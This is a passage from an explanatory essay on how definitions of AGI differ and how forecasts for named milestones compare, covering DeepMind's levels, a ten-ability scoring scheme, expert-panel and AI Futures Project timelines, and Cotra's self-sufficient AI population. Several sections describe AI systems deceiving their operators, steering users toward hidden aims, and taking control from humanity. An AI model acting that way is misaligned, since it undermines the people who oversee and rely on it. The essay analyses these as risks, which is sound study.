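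The point about handing over control is the stronger of the two, because it applies even if Drexler is right that separate services work just as well. A company could keep a person to approve major decisions at little cost, but someone who can't improve on a plan may not be able to spot its flaws. The argument does not establish that the AI overseer would have aims nobody intended. The owners chose the goal of maximising shareholder value, however badly it might turn out, and concluding that an AI would take control for its own ends requires something like Carlsmith's later steps.

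Drexler reconsidered his model four years later in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents were worth more than systems of task-focused ones. He had envisioned a specialised system for each service, but a single language model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened his case that a general agent would be much more complicated to build. He now thought people were likely to develop such agents, even though services had made them less valuable.

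### What each definition was for

These definitions differ mainly because people wrote them for different purposes. OpenAI needed a goal worth pursuing, so it could hardly define AGI as a machine that takes control from humanity. Karnofsky and Cotra needed to describe an event big enough to change how a foundation spends its money, whatever kind of software caused it. Carlsmith needed to describe the least capable system that might still be dangerous, because a higher threshold would have left out part of the risk. Drexler was also concerned with risk, but wanted to show that general ability does not have to take the form of an agent.

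| Definition | Human-level meaning | Superhuman meaning | Dangerous-agent meaning | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Roughly the same, for paid work | Not required | Not required | Company mission |
| Transformative AI | Not required | Not required | Not required | Forecasting, to guide grants |
| Virtual professional | Met, for remote work | Not required | Not required | Forecasting |
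| PASTA | Required only for science and technology | Not required | Possible but not required | Forecasting |
| APS systems | Not required | Required only for some tasks that bring power | Includes the ability and the planning, but not the unintended aims | Risk analysis |
| Comprehensive AI services | Met by the whole collection | Eventually met by the whole collection | Not required | Risk analysis |

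People still use forecasts made under one definition to support estimates under another. Carlsmith based his 65% estimate for APS systems partly on research at Open Philanthropy. He also cited Cotra's forecast for transformative AI, a forecast for AGI from the prediction site Metaculus, and the 2016 survey's forecasts for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. None of these forecasts is about APS systems. AI could transform the economy without understanding why power is useful, and a system that did understand this could become dangerous long before machines outperformed people at every task.

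## 2022–2025: language models meet some definitions and fail others

Until 2022, every system fell short of every definition of AGI, so people could disagree about what the term meant without disagreeing about whether any existing system qualified. Language models changed this. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they can translate, summarise, answer questions and write code without separate programming for each task. ChatGPT was below human level in most ways when OpenAI released it in November 2022, but it was general in a sense that no earlier system had been. Toner thinks "AGI" stopped being a useful term at that point.

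In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, people largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. More tests could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides had not agreed on which test results would show general intelligence.

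The same paper shows how much the verdict depends on the definition of AGI. It tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 and six positions on what AGI means. The claim holds if AGI means good performance on tasks, but fails if AGI is defined by graded levels of ability, human psychological tests, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions give no answer without evidence that machines are replacing workers, and the sixth position does not allow for yes-or-no verdicts. Because one person chose the positions and did all the scoring, the results are an illustration rather than a measurement.

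### Google DeepMind's levels

Later in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig went further than Bubeck's team and argued that the best chatbots already were AGI. They thought generality was the key property, and the chatbots could discuss many topics in several languages and pick up a new task from a few examples. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replied that a general system must also perform well. A model that attempts any mathematics problem but often gets the answer wrong is general but doesn't perform well enough.

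Their framework therefore grades performance and generality separately. The lowest performance level, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. The higher levels are the percentiles of skilled adults described earlier (50th, 90th, 99th and better than everyone). Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. ChatGPT was an "Emerging" AGI in 2023, although it was "Competent" at short essays and simple programming.

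Morris and colleagues also placed older definitions on this scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition matches "Emerging" AGI, Legg's matches "Competent", and the one in OpenAI's Charter is closest to the 99th-percentile level, now called "Exceptional". So in 2023, ChatGPT was an AGI by the first definition, one level short by the second, and three levels short by the third.

The framework leaves the choice of tasks to a future benchmark and does not fix how many of them a system must master. Morris and colleagues expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people have gaps too. They did not require physical tasks, pointing out that most definitions concentrate on mental tasks and that robots lag behind. Neither point shows that a cook or a nurse needs less general intelligence than an accountant. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart object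 that physical tasks are no harder to test than mental ones, and that ranking the mental above the physical is a value judgement.

Autonomy has its own scale, which describes how people and the system divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Examples of risks that appear |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | None from AI |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Loss of skills |
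| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Too much trust, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task | Mass job losses |
| 5: Agent | AI works on its own | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Greater ability makes the higher levels of autonomy practical, but people still choose which level to use, and that choice affects the risk. Suppose a system invests better than 99% of fund managers. If it only gives advice, a bad plan loses no money until a person acts on it, but if it can trade by itself, the plan can lose money before anyone has read it.

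Greater ability can reduce some risks and increase others. A system at the "Expert" level will probably fail at fewer tasks than a weaker one, but it threatens more jobs. Risk also depends on the order in which a system gains its skills. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that masters chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning.

Morris and colleagues expect most worries about existential risk to arise at the top two levels of ability, where a system might deceive its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. Their autonomy scale is less helpful for this danger because it measures how much independence people have given a system, while the dangerous-agent meaning concerns a system that takes independence nobody gave it. For example, a deceptive system could officially be a consultant while steering its users towards its own ends. Morris and colleagues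 also assume that an agent at autonomy level 5 can act as people want without constant supervision, yet they list misalignment among the risks of that level. A misaligned agent would have the autonomy of level 5 without meeting their full description of it.

### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied the kind of task list that the DeepMind framework lacked. It defines AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns of its dangers, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about language models. Omohundro, who argued in 2007 that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, is also an author, though the definition does not mention goals.

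The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists gave people many mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well or badly. They interpreted each group as a broad ability, such as working memory or visual processing. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities, gave each a maximum of 10 points, and defined AGI as a total score of 100.

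| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

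GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning about new problems, although Bubeck's team had reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of it. GPT-5 scored 7 for reasoning and full marks for mathematics, but like GPT-4 it scored zero for storing long-term memories. To earn those points, a system might have to summarise the ending of a story the user showed it yesterday, or keep applying a formatting rule it learned last week, as a person of ordinary ability does all the time. The two models stopped learning when their training ended, so each new session began without memory of the last.

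Developers can partly hide this gap by giving the model a long record of earlier work to read, one of the workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". The model has to reread the record each time it starts work. This can work for a short project, but the record gets longer and more expensive to process, and the approach breaks down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

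The scores are less exact than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of fixing a set of questions, so that companies can't train their models on the answers. As a result, two graders may reach different totals. The categories also overlap. Khoja and Hiscott report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. Some apparent weakness in reasoning is therefore weakness in vision, and the scoring can penalise it twice.

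A deeper problem is that tests designed for people may not measure the same abilities in machines. Morris and colleagues had warned that researchers would need to check this first. A person who can answer hard questions about law has probably also learned to apply the law to cases, but a model might answer them because it has seen thousands of similar questions. *Unsocial Intelligence* adds that even in people, a pattern of scores that rise and fall together does not reveal what causes it. The ten categories are a sensible checklist of what people can do, but machine abilities may not fall into the same categories.

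No scores for 2026 models seem to have appeared. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition gives totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the scores in the original paper. Early in 2026, Todd expected GPT-5.4, with software that let it work as an agent, to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every category. The 57% score is for a model from August 2025, so it is weak evidence of how close the newest systems are to meeting the definition.

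Khoja, one of the 33 authors, expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which he thought needed a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024. He gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

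### How an average hides a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory, and that lack would severely limit what it could do. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system should count as generally intelligent.

The trouble comes from adding the scores, because strength in one ability then makes up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a family of stricter averages:

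M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages, and p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product, so a single score of zero makes the result zero.

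The table compares the two averages for two invented systems, for GPT-5 as Hendrycks and colleagues scored it, and for an imagined GPT-5 with a little long-term memory.

| System | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten abilities | 90% | 90% |
| 100% on nine abilities, 0% on memory storage | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised to 30% | 60% | 54% |

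The ordinary average doesn't distinguish the first two systems, although one could hold a job and the other would forget each day's work by the next morning. The geometric mean does, but it is too sensitive to a very low score in one ability. Raising GPT-5's score in one weak ability from 0% to 30% raises its overall score from 0% to 54%.

Fourati avoids the collapse to zero by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. The result depends heavily on the replacement chosen. On the scores above, a floor of 0.0001% gives about 15%, and a floor of 1% gives about 39%. His preferred measure averages the results for every p from −1 to 1, which yields 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (He used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.) In support, he notes that 24% is closer than 58% to the 10–18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual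 puzzles. But these scores measure different things, and two low numbers can be similar by coincidence.

Changing the weights also changes the result. GPT-5 would score 44% if memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, and 63% if memory storage didn't count. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. *The Relativity of AGI* argues more generally, in mathematical form, that whether a system is an AGI depends on the mix of tasks, so the question has no answer unless the mix is stated. For a system with gaps as large as GPT-5's, the ten separate scores are far more informative than any total.

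### A cloud that looked like a point

GPT-5 easily passed some tests of human-level ability and scored zero on others. It was natural to expect more even results, because a person who does well on one kind of mental test usually does fairly well on the others. By that reasoning, a computer that could earn full marks in mathematics would also remember yesterday's conversation, and one system would meet every definition of AGI at about the same time.

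Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of many related ideas, which looks like a single point only from far away. The differences between definitions matter little when AI is far from meeting any of them, but they matter more as it gets closer. Toner thinks the best AI systems are now inside the cloud, where they meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others.

Forecasts show the same effect. If AI will meet one definition of AGI five years before another, the gap hardly matters while both are decades away, but it matters a great deal once the first is a year away. Toner imagines three people who all say "AGI". One means an existing model with tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without people, and the third means a conscious copy of the human brain. They could agree on every fact about current systems and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart.

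Uneven capabilities also separate the dangerous-agent meaning of AGI from the other two. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI as they define it, including AI that can attack power grids and AI that can start a pandemic. The closest to a dangerous agent is "Self-Sustaining AI", which can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, but its definition does not specify the system's goals.

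A model's weaknesses can also make it safer. Unless it could leave itself notes, a system that forgets everything between sessions would find it hard to pursue a hidden aim for months, however good it was at mathematics. Adding memory would make models much more useful as colleagues, but it would also remove this obstacle.

### Whether an average person must qualify

The progress of language models also started an argument within the risk community about how demanding the definition of AGI should be. Some people in online discussions hold that any definition of general intelligence must include the average person, since people are the standard example of it. A definition that requires a machine to do whatever *any* human can do would exclude everyone who has ever lived, because no one has had the talents of Einstein, a great novelist and a champion programmer all at once. They complain that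 critics call this standard "human-level" and then conclude that AGI is far off because no model is close to meeting it.

They would rather use a series of modest labels. The lowest would apply to a system that can solve unfamiliar problems about as well as some people. The next would apply to one that reasons like a typical person but may lack memory or good vision, and the third to one that can do everything an average person can on a computer. Systems that match the best humans at everything would count as superintelligence. People would then notice each step, instead of hearing "not yet AGI" until a system was already dangerous.

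Others reply that the less demanding definitions of AGI miss why people cared about it. They argue that most people can't do the things that make humanity powerful, such as inventing new technologies, so a machine with average abilities poses few of the dangers described in the literature. They also expect that people who have read for years that AGI might kill everyone will take the term to mean a system that dangerous, even though the word "general" doesn't imply danger.

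This reply is right about how some people used the word, since Yudkowsky was calling the thing he feared AGI by 2008. But it overstates how settled the usage was, because Bostrom, in his book, attributed the greatest dangers to superintelligence and treated human-level AI as a stage on the way. The history supports both sides, so it doesn't settle the question. The practical case for the modest labels is stronger, provided that people who use them also say the danger may lie elsewhere. Otherwise, someone who hears that AGI has arrived and sees no catastrophe may conclude that the warnings were false.

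The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues falls between the two positions. They reject a "superhuman aggregate" of everyone's skills, but a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every ability tested. Many ordinary adults would score lower. A deaf adult with full marks for everything else would be generally intelligent but could not reach 100%, because the test includes hearing. A full score therefore works better as evidence that a machine has no large gaps than as a minimum standard for general intelligence.

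### Whether to keep the word

Toner suggests that people stop saying "AGI". She thinks they mainly use it for two purposes. Some want to predict that AI will suddenly change the world, and she asks them to name the milestone that would cause the change. One such milestone is fully automated AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion. Another is AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and so could get rid of them and keep running. Others just want to say that AI will become much better than it is now, and she suggests they say that or use "superintelligence".

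Toner's second suggestion, to talk about superintelligence instead, may not work for long. She grants that this term is also vague, and recommends it because current systems are still far from superintelligence. If they get closer, the same confusion will return. Her suggestion to name specific milestones is better, because two people who disagree about when AI will automate AI research at least know what they disagree about.

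Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that researchers should not aim for AGI. They say that the shared word creates an illusion of agreement, and that such a vague goal makes for bad science because researchers can present almost any result as progress towards it. They also argue that it lets researchers put off deciding which kinds of generality are worth having, which leaves the decision to the few companies that can afford the largest computers.

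Financial interests can influence how AGI is defined. According to reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that test because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to pursue several specific goals and to involve more disciplines and affected communities in choosing them. They argue that a better definition of AGI, such as DeepMind's levels, wouldn't solve the problem. In their view, people value AGI as a goal because it promises to unite the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and the word will attract hype however carefully anyone defines it. They admit that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids these problems. Their case is persuasive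 as advice on what researchers should build, but it applies less to forecasters and regulators, who may need a name for a threshold even if nobody should aim for it.

Todd would also prefer more precise terms, but he doubts people will adopt them. "Transformative AI" never caught on, and almost all online searches are for "AI" or "AGI". As long as people use "AGI", he wants to keep it for systems that can do almost everything skilled humans can do. He concedes that breadth and skill are continuous, so any line is partly arbitrary. But he thinks the human level is a natural place to draw it, because a narrower system remains a tool that makes people more productive. A system with the full human range could work independently, which would be more like adding workers to the economy, or even a new species. That could bring explosive growth, or humanity could lose control.

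He also worries about people loosening the definition. If everyone agrees that AGI is already here and life goes on much as before, they will no longer treat the word as a warning about future systems.

This is a good reason to keep the stronger meaning in public debate, but the human level is less of a natural boundary than Todd suggests. A system that can act independently does not necessarily have goals of its own, so reaching human level would not by itself produce the new species he describes. And because AI abilities are so uneven, some of the effects he worries about could begin before that point. Todd accepts this himself, saying that AI might automate AI research, which could greatly speed up further progress, before it can do most other jobs.

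## 2025–2026: forecasts for named milestones

Toner advised people to name a milestone instead of saying "AGI", and by 2026 several groups of forecasters were doing so. Their dates range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because they are forecasting different milestones. Comparing their dates for the same milestone shows how much they disagree.

### What the expert panel forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have strong records of prediction. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about AGI, defined as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

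- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional "in every primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition falls between the human-level and superhuman meanings. The system must outperform nine in ten professionals, but the best may still outperform it. The word "every" makes the definition more demanding than it looks, because a system that succeeded in 499 of 500 occupations would not qualify. The cost limit probably matters less, because if costs fall as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a system that costs five times as much as a person will cost the same as a person about 14 months later.

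The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (0.8 × 50%), and it doesn't reach 50% until around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate answers.

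The panellists were also forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that the system existed, not when it would exist. This question can be settled without testing an AI in every occupation, but the answers are forecasts of colleagues' opinions rather than of technology. A panellist who expects the system in 2040 should answer 2045 if they expect five years of argument to follow, or earlier than 2040 if they expect the panel to adopt a looser idea of AGI. The Institute's own summary gives a second definition in a footnote, which describes AGI as a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition requires more skill but doesn't require success in every occupation.

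The same panel estimated how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that its impact would be comparable to that of agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans, which adds up to a 35% chance of something close to what Karnofsky called transformative AI. Their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists by 2039. The 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that many experts think AI could transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

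The panel also forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened, the best time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the rise that experts expected by December had happened in 18 days. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's later dates are also too late, although one jump does not establish a faster trend.

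### One forecaster, several milestones

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of milestones. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines four that matter here:

- **Automated coder:** an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** an AI that can also match the best human researcher's "research taste", meaning skill at choosing what to study, picking experiments and learning from them. It makes every human AI researcher obsolete.
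- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Superintelligence:** an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The project uses "AGI" for TED-AI, the superhuman meaning limited to cognitive work. The automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher fit none of the three meanings because each can be limited to one field. None of the four definitions mentions goals.

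*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives each author's forecast for when the automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo's median in August was November 2027. His median for TED-AI, as quoted by a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, was November 2028. He made both forecasts from the same evidence, so the one-year gap comes entirely from the difference between the milestones.

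Eli Lifland expected a longer gap. Around the start of 2026, his median was 2032 for the automated coder and January 2035 for TED-AI. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and 60% within three years. His date for "AGI" could therefore vary by several years depending on which milestone the term meant.

In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the superhuman AI researcher was December 2028, a month after his median for TED-AI. This puzzled the same reader, because AI research is itself a cognitive task. The word "virtually" in the definition of TED-AI may allow this order, since a TED-AI could be weak at AI research and still qualify. Still, the reversal resembles, on a smaller scale, the surveys in which researchers expected machines to master every task decades before every occupation.

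### Several forecasters, one milestone

In August, the three forecasters' medians for the automated coder were more than two years apart:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts are 26 months apart, more than twice the gap between Kokotajlo's dates for the automated coder and TED-AI.

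Lifland had already traced the source of the difference in the comments on AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), when Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and his own was mid-2030. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model's date for an automated coder was June 2028. Kokotajlo thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months, and substituting Lifland's estimate of 4.5 months moved the date to October 2028. Kokotajlo also thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of one year, while Lifland thought it would need 125 years. Substituting Lifland's figure moved the date to December 2029, within a month of the result with all of his settings.

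So only 4 of the 18 months came from disagreement about how fast AI was improving. The other 14 came from disagreement about how much improvement an automated coder requires, which Lifland attributed mostly to different views of how reliable the coder must be and how long its tasks are. This is partly a dispute about what the milestone means, so a name and a one-line definition had reduced the ambiguity but not removed it.

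The AI Futures Project defines the automated coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. One reader complained that no company will face this choice. For a long time either option would ruin the company, so nobody could settle a dispute by observing what companies do. The project accepted this weakness in a reply on its blog, but said the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse. Another reader objected that "virtually all" is too vague for a definition of TED-AI. In answer to a third reader's questions on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the project clarified that the definition includes visual and spatial work, so a TED-AI should be able to design a complex machine with hundreds of parts as well as an expert mechanical engineer can.

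### How an uncertain present changes the date

In August the team added a method based on "coding uplift", the number of times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Its simplest version assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate:

Months until the automated coder = D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Here U₀ is the uplift today, U₁ is the uplift when the automated coder arrives, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were U₀ = 2, U₁ = 20 and D = 5. The extra speed, U − 1, must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028, six months later than his overall forecast.

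The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Keeping Kokotajlo's other two numbers and changing only U₀ gives the following dates:

| Estimate of uplift in 2026 | U₀ | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest figure from a METR study | 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2 | May 2028 |
| Average in a survey of Anthropic staff | 4 | September 2027 |

METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimated how much AI helped them. The range of more than two and a half years therefore reflects uncertainty about how much AI helps now, since the milestone and the rate of progress are held fixed.

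A reader's more basic objection was that uplift multiplies what human programmers do, and any multiple of zero programmers is zero, so a large uplift doesn't show that AI can manage without them. The reply was that AI will gradually take over all of the work, which makes uplift a reasonable proxy. That is plausible if no part of the job is much harder to automate than the rest. If a few tasks are much harder, a company would still need its programmers even if AI made them 30 times faster.

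The project's older method, which extrapolates time horizons, has a similar weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that a single setting, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's milestone, the automation of 99% of AI research and development, is closer to the superhuman AI researcher than to the automated coder.

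### The change in November 2026

In autumn 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

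They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The definitions had not changed since August, so this was a change of mind. It rests most heavily on METR's estimate, which has a wide range, though other evidence also supports it. Extrapolating the recent rate of progress gives a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. When the team kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

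The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) looked at the same evidence and was slightly less convinced. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of the same milestone, a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, below 50%, though "not so far under". He worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility.

The disagreement with the expert panel is far larger, and the definitions do not explain it. A TED-AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while the panel's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile at 90% of the tasks in each occupation. A system that met the first standard would almost certainly meet the second, so if everyone agreed about progress, the panel's date should be earlier. Instead it is about two decades later. High prices, companies keeping their best systems private, and the time the panel needs to reach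 agreement might add several years, but most of the gap must reflect different expectations about how fast AI will improve. The panel answered six months before METR's estimate, and its members might give earlier dates now.

### How headlines and records mix up dates

Newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast from 2027. His forecast had moved later, but by less than the headlines implied. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), some of them had compared his old *most likely* year with a new *median*. His median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared. The two measures can differ by years within a single forecast. If a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 10% chance in each of the next eight years, the most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival doesn't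 reach 50% until the end of 2030. Reporting the first date one year and the second the next would suggest a three-year delay even if the forecast hadn't changed.

The project's own record of Kokotajlo's "AGI" medians also mixes milestones. The 2018 entry, 2070, comes from his forecast for machines reaching parity with human intelligence. The early 2020 entry, 2050, is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the next, 2030, is for a "point of no return". A 2023 entry refers to the automation of 99% of remote jobs. The project notes that he interpreted the 2018 question as something like TED-AI. Even so, the fall from 2050 to 2030 within one year could reflect new beliefs about AI, a different milestone, or both.

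### Metaculus's two questions

On Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit forecasts, two long-running questions concern general AI. The weaker one asks when a single "weakly general" system will be able to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the silver Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
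- explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The question's older web address uses the term "AGI" for this fairly modest system, so someone who follows an old link could easily mistake the forecast for one about the arrival of AGI.

The stronger question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try to identify the machine. The system must also average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

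*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that in February 2026 Metaculus forecast a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. On 4 September, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog reported a median of February 2033, so the forecast had barely changed. Over roughly the same period, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved from December 2030 to November 2028.

Even so, the two forecasts are hard to compare because neither milestone implies the other. A TED-AI could outperform every architect and lawyer but lack the dexterity to assemble a model car, while a system that passed all of Metaculus's tests might be unable to do an accountant's job for a month. A Metaculus forecaster who says 2033 may therefore agree with Kokotajlo about cognitive work but expect robots to take longer.

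Lists of AGI forecasts usually ignore such differences. The scorecard puts Elon Musk's prediction (the end of 2026), the Metaculus forecast and the survey of 2,778 AI researchers in a single column. It lists 2040 for the survey, although the survey's dates for a 50% chance were 2047 and 2116, depending on the milestone. The scorecard includes a caveat that definitions vary enough to make the comparison approximate.

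### When AI could survive without people

The milestones so far measure what AI can do, and none requires it to have goals. Cotra proposed one more closely connected to catastrophe. In Planned Obsolescence, she defines a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a set of AI systems, with their chips, robots and power supply, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

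At first the AIs would need robots to repair power stations and data centres. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch those into chips and build more data centres. Eventually they would need new materials and energy sources, which would require new science.

Cotra chose this milestone because it marks the earliest date at which AIs could cause human extinction and survive it. Extinction through AI could come earlier if a system were indifferent to its own survival or obeyed a person who wanted everyone dead.

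The date depends on what people build as well as on what AI can do. If humans still ran the power stations by hand, a capable AI might not have enough robots to replace them. Cotra accepts this dependence because she expects companies in the AI industry to automate their own operations within a couple of years of being able to. In January 2026 she thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She suspected that many people who say AGI is already here would find this forecast absurd, and she considered that a strength of the milestone. People who accept the same forecast about "virtually all cognitive tasks" may be imagining very different futures, and they would soon discover this if they discussed whether robots will mine quartz.

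The philosopher Toby Ord prefers a looser target, the deadline for solving alignment, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. A deadline is more useful than a list of abilities for planning safety research, because research that finishes after a misaligned system has taken control is too late, even if that system still can't assemble a model car. But the deadline might pass without anyone noticing, which would make forecasts of it very hard to check.

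Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction between the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the later moments when AIs are visibly in charge or everyone is dead. He also reports that Christiano, who once defended a slow takeoff, warned in November 2026 of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. This is compatible with Cotra's forecast, because Christiano was describing how soon AIs might take control, while Cotra was estimating when they could manage without humans.

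The table gives the date for a 50% chance unless it states otherwise.

| Milestone | Nearest meaning of AGI | Forecaster | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
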